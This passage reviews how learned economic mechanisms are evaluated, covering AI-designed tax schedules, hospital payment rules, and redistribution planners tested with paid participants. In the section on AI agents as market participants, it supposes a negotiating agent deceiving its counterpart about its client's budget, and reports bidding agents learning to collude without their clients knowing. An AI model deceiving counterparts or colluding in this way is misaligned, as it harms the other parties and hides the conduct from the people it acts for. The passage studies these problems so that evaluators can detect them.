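The researchers could not find a trading screen that people were able to use, so they switched trading off. Trade was the reason Saez's formula went wrong in the simulation, so the test with people left out the learned tax's main advantage. People also produced much less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the bracket limits by three. They dropped 14 of the 125 games because the group had earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, a rule meant to remove games spoiled by bad connections or idle players. But if a tax discouraged work, the rule could have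 removed some of the evidence.

Unlike the simulated workers, the players also shut rivals out of areas with resources and trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute this to the lack of trade, which gave players less reason to want their neighbours to prosper.

### The LLM Economist

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, replaced the trained workers with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that plays a hundred different people. Each simulated worker has a wage level drawn from American census data and a short biography, such as that of a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The worker decides how many hours to work each week. A planner, also a language model, reads a summary of incomes and welfare along with the best tax rates so far, then moves each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Both sides learn only from the record in their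 prompts, without further training.

The planner's score is calculated by dividing each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adding up the results. The division is meant to give poorer workers more weight. An extra unit of utility for someone who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as one for someone who earns $200,000.

But workers choose their own incomes, which has an odd effect on the score. Suppose a worker earns 20 and has a utility of 10, and a tax change leads the worker to earn 30 and have a utility of 12.

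| | Income before tax | Utility | Utility ÷ income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| After the change | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |

The worker is better off, but the score falls. A planner that maximises this score can therefore gain by discouraging people from earning. The planner does not seem to have done this on a large scale, since Karten and colleagues found that incomes before tax stayed stable. The AI Economist also weighted utility by the inverse of income, but it rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so raising everyone's income by the same proportion left them unchanged.

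More importantly, the score in one version of the experiment also depends on whether each worker judges the tax acceptable, because an unsatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. One entrepreneur, for example, is satisfied because he keeps 68% of his next dollar, above his target of 65%, and pays less than 25% of his income overall. The researchers had language models set the penalty, without data from surveys or experiments with people, so that a mismatch in a single tax bracket would halve a worker's utility for the year.

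The size of the penalty can determine which tax is better. Take two workers, leaving aside the income weights. Tax A gives each a utility of 100 and satisfies both. Tax B gives each a utility of 110 before any penalty but leaves one dissatisfied. Without a penalty, B's total utility is 220, compared with 200 for A, but a penalty of 50, half of each worker's utility under A, reduces B's total to 170. B is better only if the penalty is below 20, and the experiment provides no evidence of whether the penalty is that small for real people.

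In the version with the penalty, the planner's tax scores 193 and a tax based on Saez's method scores 214, compared with 100 for the American schedule. For one worker whose progress Karten and colleagues show in detail, the final tax restored almost all the utility lost to dissatisfaction. The planner's 93% gain may therefore depend heavily on a penalty that the researchers introduced themselves.

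Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's taxes, but in their results Saez's taxes did better. Saez's method also did better in a simpler version without the penalty. In both cases, the researchers started from the planner's own tax and searched for improvements near it, so Saez's method was not an independent rival. The comparison suggests that the planner stopped short of the best tax available.

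### Hospital rules written as code

A neural-network tax planner outputs rates without explanations. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search to rules that a person can read. A short program runs the simulated hospital by setting bonuses, capacity and the weights in a performance score, and a regulator could check it line by line. A language model proposes edits to the program, a simulator called Medi-Sim scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further edits.

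Each simulated care team acts to raise its own utility, which increases with profit, patients' health and bonuses, and falls when the workload becomes too heavy. Teams can record patients as sicker than they are (up-coding), choose easier patients, delay treatment, put in less effort, or change who gets scarce resources. Hospitals up-code because sicker patients bring in higher payments.

Blocking one response to a payment rule can make another worse. Suppose a complex patient costs 10,000 pounds to treat and brings in 9,000, while a simple one costs 4,000 and brings in 5,000. If the hospital up-codes the complex patient, recording them as sicker than they are, it receives 12,000 and makes 2,000. If an audit stops this, the hospital would lose 1,000 by treating the patient, so a hospital that cares mainly about money will turn them away. An evaluator who measured only up-coding would call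 the audit a success. In Medi-Sim, blocking up-coding more than doubled the selection of easy patients. Wang and colleagues call this effect pressure migration.

The best program came from a search that rewarded the hospital's funds and reputation and penalised unsafe waiting, up-coding and rejected patients, among other things. With this program, up-coding disappeared, rejections halved, and the hospital made most of what it would have made with a profit-seeking program. When the search rewarded profit alone, up-coding increased.

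The main result is weaker because the search could adjust both the hospital's rules and some of the numbers that determine how care teams respond to them, including how strongly a coder reacts to the chance of extra payment and to the threat of an audit. A real health service can change what it pays and what it inspects, but it cannot choose how strongly its doctors react. A cleaner test would fix those numbers first and let the search change only the rules.

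### Checking the simulation itself

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships measured under one policy may not hold after the policy changes, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In the tax example, an official who has only seen people earn a steady 100 coins a year will predict that the new schedule will raise 120 coins over two years. Once people learn to bunch their income into one year, it raises only 80.

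Zheng and colleagues claim that their method escapes the critique because the simulated workers adapt to every tax the planner tries. The method does avoid the official's mistake, but the workers' tastes are still fixed by a formula that sets how much they value money and dislike effort. To apply the results to real people, someone would have to estimate those tastes from data on people living under existing taxes. Behavioural clones are more directly exposed to the critique because they are trained on how people played under earlier rules.

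Some ways of checking a simulation prove much less than others. Karten and colleagues show that their simulated workers' starting incomes closely match American census data. This confirms that they built the right population, but not that a simulated nurse would cut her hours as much as a real one if her taxes went up.

Wang and colleagues checked that Medi-Sim reproduces nine known findings about hospitals, such as up-coding under profit pressure and the gaming of targets. This is better evidence because it concerns behaviour. But the simulator matched only the direction of each finding. Wang and colleagues had also taken the simulator's five types of care-team response from the same field of research, so some of the agreement was built in. The evidence would be more convincing if the simulator predicted the size of an effect that nobody had used to build it. For example, hospitals in the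 American Medicare programme responded to a change in the price of diagnoses by recording different diagnoses, not by treating more patients. An evaluator could enter the old and new prices and compare the predicted amount of re-coding with the actual amount.

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that a simulation can supply evidence about policies no country has tried, but the evidence is only as good as the model and its fit to the data.

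### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about work, money and fairness, which might help them simulate participants realistically, but how well they do so depends on the test. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had a language model play each of them. The model matched people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people with their simulated "digital twins" across 19 studies, many of them experiments, and found much weaker agreement, with an average correlation of only about 0.2 between a person's answer and the twin's. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did.

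How much such errors matter depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure support for a mechanism or only compare it with another. Suppose real support for two mechanisms is 50% and 53%. If the simulated people overstate support for both by 10 points, the results are 60% and 63%, and the second mechanism still wins. If they overstate support for the first by 10 points and for the second by 5, the results are 60% and 58%, and the wrong one wins. A check on a single mechanism cannot reveal whether the error differs between mechanisms, so researchers need to compare simulated and real people under at least two mechanisms.

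Simulated people can also be too similar to each other. This makes outcomes look more equal than they would be among real people, which improves a mechanism's score on any measure that includes the Gini coefficient or the position of the worst-off person. Karten and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their simulated population. They drew characteristics such as age and occupation separately, so the combinations only roughly match those of real people.

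The biographies are a further difficulty. Karten and colleagues tell their entrepreneur in his prompt that higher taxes feel to him like "a punishment for success", so when he objects to higher taxes, he is mostly repeating the prompt. The choice of model matters too. The LLM Economist reached 90% of the highest welfare the researchers had found with Llama-3.1-8B, and 98% with GPT-4o, a larger model. That difference shows that GPT-4o is better at maximising a score, which may make it a worse imitation of people, since they often don't maximise anything.

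A form of the Lucas critique also applies to language models, because their training text describes how people behaved under past and present rules. A learned mechanism may be unlike any of those rules, and in that case the model has the least evidence about how people would behave.

### Changing the assumptions

Nobody can confirm every assumption, so an evaluator should find out which ones the result depends on. This sensitivity analysis should cover both the welfare function and the participants' behaviour. As a simple example, the table shows the tax rate from Saez's formula with α fixed at 1.5, for different elasticities and values of G, the weight the planner gives to people above the income in question.

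| Elasticity (e) | G = 0 | G = 0.4 | G = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 44% | 21% |
| 0.87 | 43% | 31% | 13% |
| 3 | 18% | 12% | 4% |

Two people who agree completely about how workers behave can recommend tax rates of 57% and 21% because they disagree about how much high earners matter. If they share the same values but disagree about behaviour, they can recommend 62% and 12%. Published estimates span a similar range, with Tacchetti and colleagues citing best tax rates from about 20% to about 80%, depending on the assumed elasticity.

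In The AI Economist, the ranking of two taxes depended on how they were scored. Saez's tax always beat the American schedule on weighted utility, but the American schedule often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A study that reported only one of these scores would have given readers a confident answer that the other score contradicts.

Another assumption to vary is how long participants have to adapt to a rule change. In the LLM Economist, workers took about 120 steps to settle after a tax change. When the planner revised taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best known welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps.

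In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated people who pay into shared pools with their neighbours and receive a share of what the pools produce. When the pools were divided equally, people stopped contributing. When shares depended on what each person had put in, about half contributed and inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A neural network that divided the pools raised contributions to nearly 100% and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3. Simpler rules may still hold up better when conditions change.

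Oin and colleagues then studied the network's decisions and wrote a short rule that imitates them, based on how many neighbours a person has. The rule keeps people with few neighbours from falling too low to contribute, rewards contributions from those with a middling number, and limits how much the best-connected people accumulate. It performed nearly as well as the network and was more robust when they changed the pattern of connections and the settings of the game. However, the simulated people followed a fixed formula for changing their strategies, so these tests do not show that the rule would be robust to the way real people decide.

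### When AI agents are the participants

Software already bids for advertising space, and companies now sell AI agents that book travel or trade on a customer's behalf. Karten and colleagues present the LLM Economist partly as a way of preparing to govern such agents. In a simulation of this kind of market, evaluators can test the same language model that will take part, rather than using a model as a stand-in for a person. The results may not hold after an update to the model, so evaluators need to repeat the test whenever the agents change.

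Deciding what to measure is harder. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over a used laptop that is worth 100 pounds to the buyer and 60 to the seller.

| Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 95 | 5 | 35 | 40 |

Every price between 60 and 100 is equally efficient. If the buyer's agent falsely claims that its client can pay no more than 70, and the seller's agent accepts the claim, the price may settle at 65. Total surplus is the same as if both had been honest, so a test that measures only efficiency would give the same score to an honest market and to one in which a deceptive model takes most of the gains. Lying reduces efficiency only when it prevents a trade. If the seller's agent insists on at least 80 and the buyer's agent will not go above 70, there is no sale and the 40 pounds of surplus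 is lost. An evaluator should therefore record how truthful each model is, what each side gains, and how many worthwhile deals fail.

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn to collude against everyone else. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study of repeated auctions between programs that learned to bid by trial and error. Collusion was more common when winners paid their own bids than when they paid the second-highest bid. A winner that pays its own bid needs to beat its rival by only a small step, which makes it easier for the bidders to return to low bids together. Telling the bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the auction more competitive.

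Measuring total surplus would not reveal this either. If two advertisers each value a slot at 10 pounds, one of them gets it whether the price is 9 or 1. The surplus is 10 either way, but at the lower price the advertiser keeps 8 pounds more and the website that sold the slot gets 8 pounds less. The agents can collude without anyone having designed them to, and may do so without either client knowing.

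In all these markets, the evaluator has to decide whose welfare the score counts. An AI agent's reward may leave out things its client cares about. For example, a booking agent rewarded for finding low fares may choose a flight at four in the morning. The workers in the LLM Economist lose utility when they work longer hours, which makes sense for a nurse but not for software whose owner pays for its computing time. When agents act for people, the evaluator has to measure the people's gains and losses, by asking them or observing what they do with the result.

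People who have no agent in the market are the easiest to leave out. In Medi-Sim, the objective that produced the best program rewards the hospital's funds and reputation, and accounts for patients mainly through penalties for treating them badly. Similarly, a recommendation system can raise the combined gains of sellers and the platform while giving users worse suggestions. Adding users' gains to the total helps only if they are weighted heavily enough to affect the result.

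## Laboratory experiments with paid participants

Simulated people respond to a mechanism only in ways that their designers or training data allow. In a laboratory experiment, real people play a game for money under a learned mechanism, and researchers compare the results with those under other rules. Most of these experiments now run online, with players recruited from websites that offer small paid tasks. A half-hour game can't reproduce a tax system, but it can show whether people behave as researchers assumed when they trained the mechanism. Players can also say which rule they prefer after trying both.

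### The investment game

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a neural network to win votes from the people whose money it redistributed. Their game has four players and lasts ten rounds. In every round one player, chosen at random, receives 10 coins, and each of the others receives 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a mechanism, which the players knew as the "referee", divides it among them.

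Koster and colleagues compared the learned mechanism with three simple rules. The rule they call strict egalitarian divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays people according to their contributions, so everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 receives as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

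Suppose the richer player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and the others each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round, including the 5 coins the richer player kept.

| Rule | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Shares by contribution | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Shares by contribution relative to endowment | 7.5 | 5.0 |

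Under equal shares, a contributed coin returns 0.4 coins to the person who gave it. The richer player would have ended the round with 12.4 coins if she had contributed nothing. Paying by contribution removes the temptation to hold coins back but preserves the gap between rich and poor. Paying by relative contribution narrows the gap, but the richer player ends up with 7.5 coins when she could have kept all 10.

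In a first experiment with 756 people, players responded much as these incentives suggest. The richer player's contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose when the fund paid players in proportion to their contributions. When it paid by relative contribution, poorer players learned to contribute more, while the richer player's contributions stayed flat. To win votes, a planner therefore has to redistribute enough to satisfy the poorer players without discouraging the richer player from contributing.

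### Training on clones

Real people could not play the millions of games that training requires, so Koster and colleagues trained behavioural clones on about 4,000 records from pilot games. Each clone, a neural network with a memory, took in every player's coins, contributions and payouts and predicted how many coins one player would contribute in the next round. Training adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the contributions real players had made. The researchers chose its size and settings by how well it predicted the play of 384 other people.

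The clones also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was her payout from the fund relative to her endowment, the number of coins she received each round. The probability that a clone voted for mechanism A over mechanism B was

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is the difference between the player's total payouts under A and B, divided by her endowment. A player who receives 2 coins a round and gets 2 more coins from the fund under A over the whole game has a d of 1, so her clone votes for A with probability 80%. The richer player's clone needs 10 more coins to reach the same probability.

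This formula leaves out the coins a player keeps. If a clone contributed 3 more coins under A and got exactly 3 more back, it would be more likely to vote for A even though its total was the same. The clones' votes were therefore an imperfect proxy for human votes, and only an election among people could show whether training had exploited the difference.

The planner was a separate network that took in the current round's endowments and contributions and output each player's share of the fund. Training over about ten million simulated games increased the number of votes the planner won against the relative-contribution rule. The researchers chose that rule as the opponent because it had won a tournament between many mixtures of the three simple rules, which was also played by clones. After testing each trained planner on new human groups, they added the data to the training set and repeated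 the process.

### The election results

In the final tests, each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under each of two mechanisms in random order. The players then voted on which one to use for four more paid rounds. A mechanism's chance of being used equaled its share of the group's votes, so three votes out of four gave it a 75% chance. Nobody can gain under this system by voting against their real preference.

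| Opponent of the learned mechanism | Voters | Votes for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Shares by contribution | 740 | 60.8% |
| Shares by contribution relative to endowment | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Mechanism trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The win over equal shares is the largest of these but the least informative. The game presented each referee as someone who adjusted an equal split, so under equal shares the players saw a referee who changed nothing. They had also just practised under equal shares. Koster and colleagues ran additional games in which players tried shares by contribution after the practice rounds, and the learned mechanism still won.

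The relative-contribution rule, a one-line formula, was much harder to beat. The learned mechanism won 64.5% of the votes against it when everyone had the same endowment, and 54.5% under moderate inequality. In the most unequal versions, where redistribution mattered most, it won 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

The two rules were similar. The learned mechanism also paid people roughly in proportion to the share of their coins they contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. The researchers could describe the mechanism this simply because they built it without memory, so its decisions depended only on the current round.

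To test whether the clones were necessary, Koster and colleagues trained a second planner with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings. With unequal endowments, this planner paid mostly the three poorer players, who held three quarters of the votes. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank and even the poorer players suffered. With equal endowments, the two learned mechanisms performed about equally well. Tacchetti and colleagues give reasons why people may not behave like the rational players in models. For example, people often think only a step or two ahead, and many prefer equal divisions even when contributions were unequal. The second planner's failure suggests that mechanisms designed in simulations such as the AI Economist, whose workers also maximise their own reward, may fail with real people too.

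The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Unlike the planner, they could remember what players had done in earlier rounds. They responded less to contributions than the planner did, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had contributed generously. An hour is very little practice compared with the planner's ten million games, so the comparison does not show that people cannot design as good a rule. The simple relative-contribution formula came closer to beating the planner than these referees did, although the researchers tested the referees in only one version of the game.

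### What a majority can hide

These votes are better evidence than an ordinary opinion poll because the voters had experienced both mechanisms and their choice affected their pay. But like any majority vote, they can favor a mechanism that leaves one person much worse off to give the others small gains.

In the investment game, the richer player's single vote did little to protect her, but she had some protection because she could stop contributing, and the planner trained on clones of real players learned to keep her in the game. Many minorities have no power of this kind. Patients with a rare disease, for instance, cannot make a health service reconsider by refusing to take part, and training a planner on majority votes would do little to make it fund their treatment.

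Koster and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it less acute in their game because the poorer players are the majority. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected majorities. An evaluator can also report votes and earnings separately for each type of player, as this study did for votes, along with the largest loss any player suffered under the winning rule.

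### HCMD-zero and the missing data

Clones trained on past games may mislead the planner about a new mechanism. For example, suppose all the data come from games with equal shares, and the planner tries a rule that pays nothing to people who contribute less than half their coins. The clones were not trained on any such rule, so their response to it is unreliable. If it is wrong, the planner may use the rest of its training to improve a mechanism that people will reject. Only people playing under the new mechanism could supply better data, which is the paradox that Tacchetti and colleagues describe.

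Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, deal with this paradox by approaching the new mechanism in small steps. They used the same investment game, but began with an untrained mechanism and no hand-made rivals. Each cycle had three steps:

1. New groups of people played two games under the current mechanism and voted for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers trained clones on all the data collected so far, both to contribute and to vote.
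3. The planner competed for the clones' votes against a copy of itself, and the improved version became the mechanism for the next cycle.

Both games in a cycle had the same rules, so they differed only in how people happened to play. The researchers could therefore learn from the votes which outcomes people liked, without supplying a second mechanism. Training the planner in short bursts kept it from moving far beyond the behaviour in the clones' training data.

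The process stopped after seven cycles, when further training no longer won many more votes from the clones. It had involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. The mechanism had become steadily harsher towards people who contributed little. In one version of the game, a richer player who gave nothing while the others gave 2 coins each received 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6.1% after the seventh. The final mechanism resembled the one from the Democratic AI study but took about a quarter as many games to produce. Two different training procedures arrived at similar rules, which is some evidence that the rule suits this game and was not a quirk of one set of clones.

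People's behaviour also seems to have changed as the mechanism did. On games from the fourth cycle, the second cycle's clones made errors 23.3% larger than the fourth cycle's clones did, and the third cycle's clones made errors 13.8% larger. These figures probably overstate the change, because the fourth cycle's clones had trained on those same games and on more data overall.

In the final test, new players gave the mechanism 54.3% of their votes against the relative-contribution rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The mechanism also did no better than that rule on total earnings or equality. Balaguer and colleagues therefore showed that the method can match a good hand-made rule without being given it in advance, but they provided only weak evidence that it can beat one.

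Outside the laboratory, the method would require people to live under every unfinished version of a mechanism. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is a small bonus, but not when the mechanism allocates hospital beds. Balaguer and colleagues recommend using the method only where collecting data this way is safe, and suggest starting from simulated data or ruling out harmful policies in advance.

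### The common pool

In the investment game, players receive new coins every round however badly the last one went, but shared resources such as fisheries can collapse. Tacchetti and colleagues describe one earlier experiment on cooperation in which an AI system with a fixed policy advised people to cut ties with uncooperative partners, and cooperation increased. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, instead trained a planner to decide how much of a shared resource each person received. Their final dataset includes 4,952 participants from Britain and the United States.

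Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units and can never hold more. In each round, a "manager" offers each player part of the pool. Each player decides how much to keep as earnings and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If the manager offers everyone 50 units and they each keep about 14, the remaining 36 grow back to 50 and the pool stays full. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks to 140 after one round, 98 after two and 69 after three.

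The researchers first tested three simple rules, each with 40 groups playing for up to 40 rounds. When offers were equal, people could keep everything without any immediate loss, and all four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games. When offers were proportional to what each player had last returned, the pool survived in 60% of games, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing even once received nothing from then on, so the pool often survived because only one person was left to use it. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of games.

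The planner was trained to maximize the players' total earnings, with clones based on 537 earlier games in place of people. With real players, it produced about 150% more surplus than proportional offers, the most productive of the simple rules. Its Gini coefficient was also lower, just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of the planner's games, more than half of them with all four players. Equal offers and the even mixture had still lower Gini coefficients, about 0.1, but only because everyone earned little, so a low coefficient alone does not show that a mechanism succeeded.

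Unlike the proportional rule, the planner gave people another chance. It typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that gave the player something to return. It also allocated more strictly when the pool was low and more equally when the pool was full.

### How well the clones predicted people

The common-pool study provides the best evidence so far that behavioural clones can predict how people will respond to a new mechanism. For each rule, Koster and colleagues compared simulated and human games on total earnings, inequality, how long the pool lasted and how many players continued to receive offers. The two sets of results overlapped closely on all four measures.

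For a stricter test, the researchers wrote a new rule that imitated the planner. The clones' training data included no games played under this rule. The clones predicted that it would do about as well as the planner, and it did when people played under it. Tests like this partly answer the Lucas critique.

However, the new rule was a blend of equal and proportional offers, and the clones had seen many fixed blends of the two. Their success therefore shows that they could predict behaviour under a rule fairly similar to familiar ones, but not that they could do so under an entirely different mechanism. The researchers had also selected the clones partly for how much surplus they produced in simulated games under the simple rules, so some of the agreement on those rules may come from the selection. Matching the results of whole groups is also easier than predicting what one person will do,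 because individual errors can cancel out.

The clones also predicted that a game allowed to continue would last an average of 271 rounds under the planner, compared with 105 under proportional offers. Nobody has tested these predictions. The games people played lasted only a small fraction of that time, and the clones were trained on games no longer than those.

### A simple rule that players preferred

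The planner's policy was hard to explain, so Koster and colleagues tried to capture its main features in a formula. Their rule mixes equal and proportional offers, with a weight on the equal part of

w = (R/200)^22

where R is the size of the pool. They chose the exponent of 22 because it produced the most surplus with the clones. The table shows what happens to a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

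| Pool (R) | Weight on equal offers (w) | Player's next offer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole units, so a player offered less than 1 has nothing to return. Under this rule, a player who returned nothing remains shut out until the pool recovers to about 169, when her offers become large enough for her to return something again.

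With 40 groups under each rule, the formula and the planner produced about the same surplus, and the formula produced less inequality. The researchers then trained new clones on 990 games, including games with the first planner and the formula, and used the clones to train a second planner. In a test with 80 groups under each rule, groups under the second planner earned more than groups under the formula. The test statistic implies that a random group under the planner earned more than a random group under the formula about 61% of the time. But earnings within the planner's group were also more unequal about 76% of the time.

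After the game, players rated their manager on a five-point scale. Those who had played under the formula rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play with it again. The planner was therefore better if welfare is measured by total surplus, but the formula was better if it is measured by players' approval.

This disagreement may partly reflect what the players knew. The instructions explained how the formula worked, including that its manager would be more generous when the pool was full. The researchers deliberately told players under the planner only that their manager aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible. People probably found the formula easier to understand because it was explained to them, and they may have thought it fairer for the same reason.

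The ratings may also reflect players' own earnings. Suppose the formula gives each of four players 25 coins, while the planner gives them 48, 24, 20 and 16. The planner produces 108 coins instead of 100, but three of the four players earn less and could prefer the formula purely out of self-interest, without caring about fairness or explanations. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the ratings of players who earned the same amount under the two rules.

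### Comparing votes, payoffs and ratings

Payoffs show how much each player gained, which votes and ratings do not. Payoffs are the natural measure when a mechanism's only important effect is on people's income. But they miss everything else about living under the mechanism, such as the annoyance of an arbitrary manager or the effort of working out the rules.

Votes can take such things into account, but they force everyone to choose between the options on offer, even someone who dislikes both. Ratings let players say they dislike both, and can show what they liked or disliked. In the Democratic AI study, players answered seven questions after voting, including which referee was fairer and which would lead to everyone doing better. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), lists all seven.

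People lose nothing by giving a high rating, however, and may use ratings to express general approval. Players in that study called the learned mechanism "more transparent and predictable" than equal shares, even though no rule is easier to predict than an equal split. Koster and colleagues note that this seems incongruous. Perhaps the players liked the mechanism and rated it highly on everything, or perhaps they were judging how predictable their earnings were, since other people's contributions tended to collapse under equal shares. Either way, the ratings don't measure how transparent and predictable players found the rule itself.

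Another limitation of the common-pool experiment was that each player rated only the manager they had played with, so players couldn't compare the two managers and didn't know what they would have earned under the other. To settle which rule is better, researchers could explain both equally well, have the same people play under each, and then tell them how much they earned under both. They could then hold a vote, and could also use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to find the smallest payment for which a player would accept the rule she liked less. If players would give up more than the other rule's extra earnings to keep the simple formula, the formula serves their preferences better despite its lower surplus.

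### Voting on words

Researchers have also used people's preferences to train systems that produce text. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate agreement comes from a free exchange of reasons. It is a mechanism in the sense used here because it turns what people report into an outcome the group shares.

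Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. This is in effect an election among simulated voters, which the redistribution planner also used during training. Here, though, the real members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

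British participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, who could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group endorsed, so professionals might have done better. Participants also rated the system's statements as clearer and more informative, and groups were less divided after the process than before. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements took account of dissenting opinions without abandoning the majority's position, which somewhat eases the worry that the majority would override the minority.

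People who endorse a statement are not necessarily better off for it. Two neighbours may both endorse the sentence "The council should spend fairly on roads and buses" and still disagree about how to divide the budget. A vote for a mechanism in the investment game affected the voter's pay for the next four rounds, but nobody gained or lost money depending on which statement the group endorsed. A test of welfare would have to track how the statement shaped an actual decision and measure that decision's effects on the people concerned.

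The process may also not deserve its name. Participants communicated only with the system, through text, so they could not question one another's reasons. The system can't check whether the opinions it combines rest on false claims, so a group could converge on a clear, widely endorsed statement based on a mistake they all share.

### Small stakes

People played for small sums in all the redistribution experiments. The Democratic AI study took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. In the common-pool study, a unit was worth 0.8 pence. With a full pool and equal offers, a player who behaved sustainably kept about 11 pence a round, while one who took everything kept 40 pence. That difference of about 29 pence is small enough that a person can easily afford to be generous or to punish others.

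Evidence from other games suggests that such behaviour can change when more money is at stake. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Steffen Andersen and colleagues raised the sum a thousandfold in villages in north-east India and reported in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) that people became much less likely to reject low offers.

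This matters for learned mechanisms because their training depends on how people react to being treated badly. The richer player in the investment game could punish an unfavourable rule by withdrawing her coins. If people put up with worse treatment when they have more at stake, clones trained on games played for small sums will overstate how readily people withdraw. A planner trained on more accurate clones might then learn to take more from the minority without losing its cooperation.

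### Who takes part, and who drops out

The two investment-game studies and the common-pool study all recruited participants through crowdworking websites. Researchers can use these sites to recruit thousands of people and arrange live games between strangers. However, crowdworkers are familiar with such tasks and can leave at any time. They also chose to take part, whereas people usually cannot choose whether to take part in a tax or a public health system.

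In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues collected no demographic data and say they do not know whether the mechanism works equally well for people of different ages or genders. They can compare players who earned a lot with those who earned little, but they can't tell whether any social group consistently did worse.

The researchers left out games in which any player dropped out, about 10% of the total, which may also hide dissatisfaction. A player whom the manager has shut out receives nothing and has nothing to decide, so she has less reason to stay. If she leaves, the results omit the game in which the mechanism treated her worst. This would make the rules that exclude people most often look better than they are.

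### Short games

A mechanism's early results may be misleading if people have not yet learned how to exploit it or benefit from it. To check for this, Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three common-pool games in a row, with half the groups under the second planner and half under proportional offers. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round, so players could not plan for a known last round.

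The planner's groups earned more in all three games, and their lead grew as players gained experience. Their surplus rose between the first game and the third, while the surplus of groups under proportional offers fell, even though those groups had received extra instructions on how to keep the pool full. But the researchers did not include their simple formula in this experiment, so experienced players might do just as well under a rule they can understand.

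The effects of other interventions fade within a single session. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) tested default settings in a different common-pool game. People took more from the pool than those with no default when the default was to take a lot, and less when it was restrained. Both effects were temporary, and the restrained default's faded sooner. If the game had ended after a few rounds, the researchers might have recommended a nudge that soon stops working. Evaluators should therefore report results round by round, since an average over all rounds can show an effect that has disappeared by the end.

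Even three games in a row take less than a day, so they can show whether people learn the rules, but not whether people would hire an accountant, form a pressure group or tell their friends about a loophole.

### People who know they are training the system

Players in a training experiment can influence later versions of the mechanism by how they play. Suppose a richer player in an early cycle of HCMD-zero is willing to contribute 6 coins but contributes none. The clones learn that richer players withdraw easily, so the next planner offers those players a larger share. She loses some income in the early cycle but gets a better rule later.

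A participant benefits from manipulating the training only if she expects to live under the later mechanism. In the Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues used exclusion lists to stop people from taking part again, although they could not be certain that every participant was new. This removed most of the selfish reason to manipulate the training. In a tax system, by contrast, the same people provide the data and live under the results for decades, and large companies can coordinate their behaviour. The voting rule in the Democratic AI study was strategyproof only for the bonus rounds that followed, so it did not protect against people voting to change what the planner learned.

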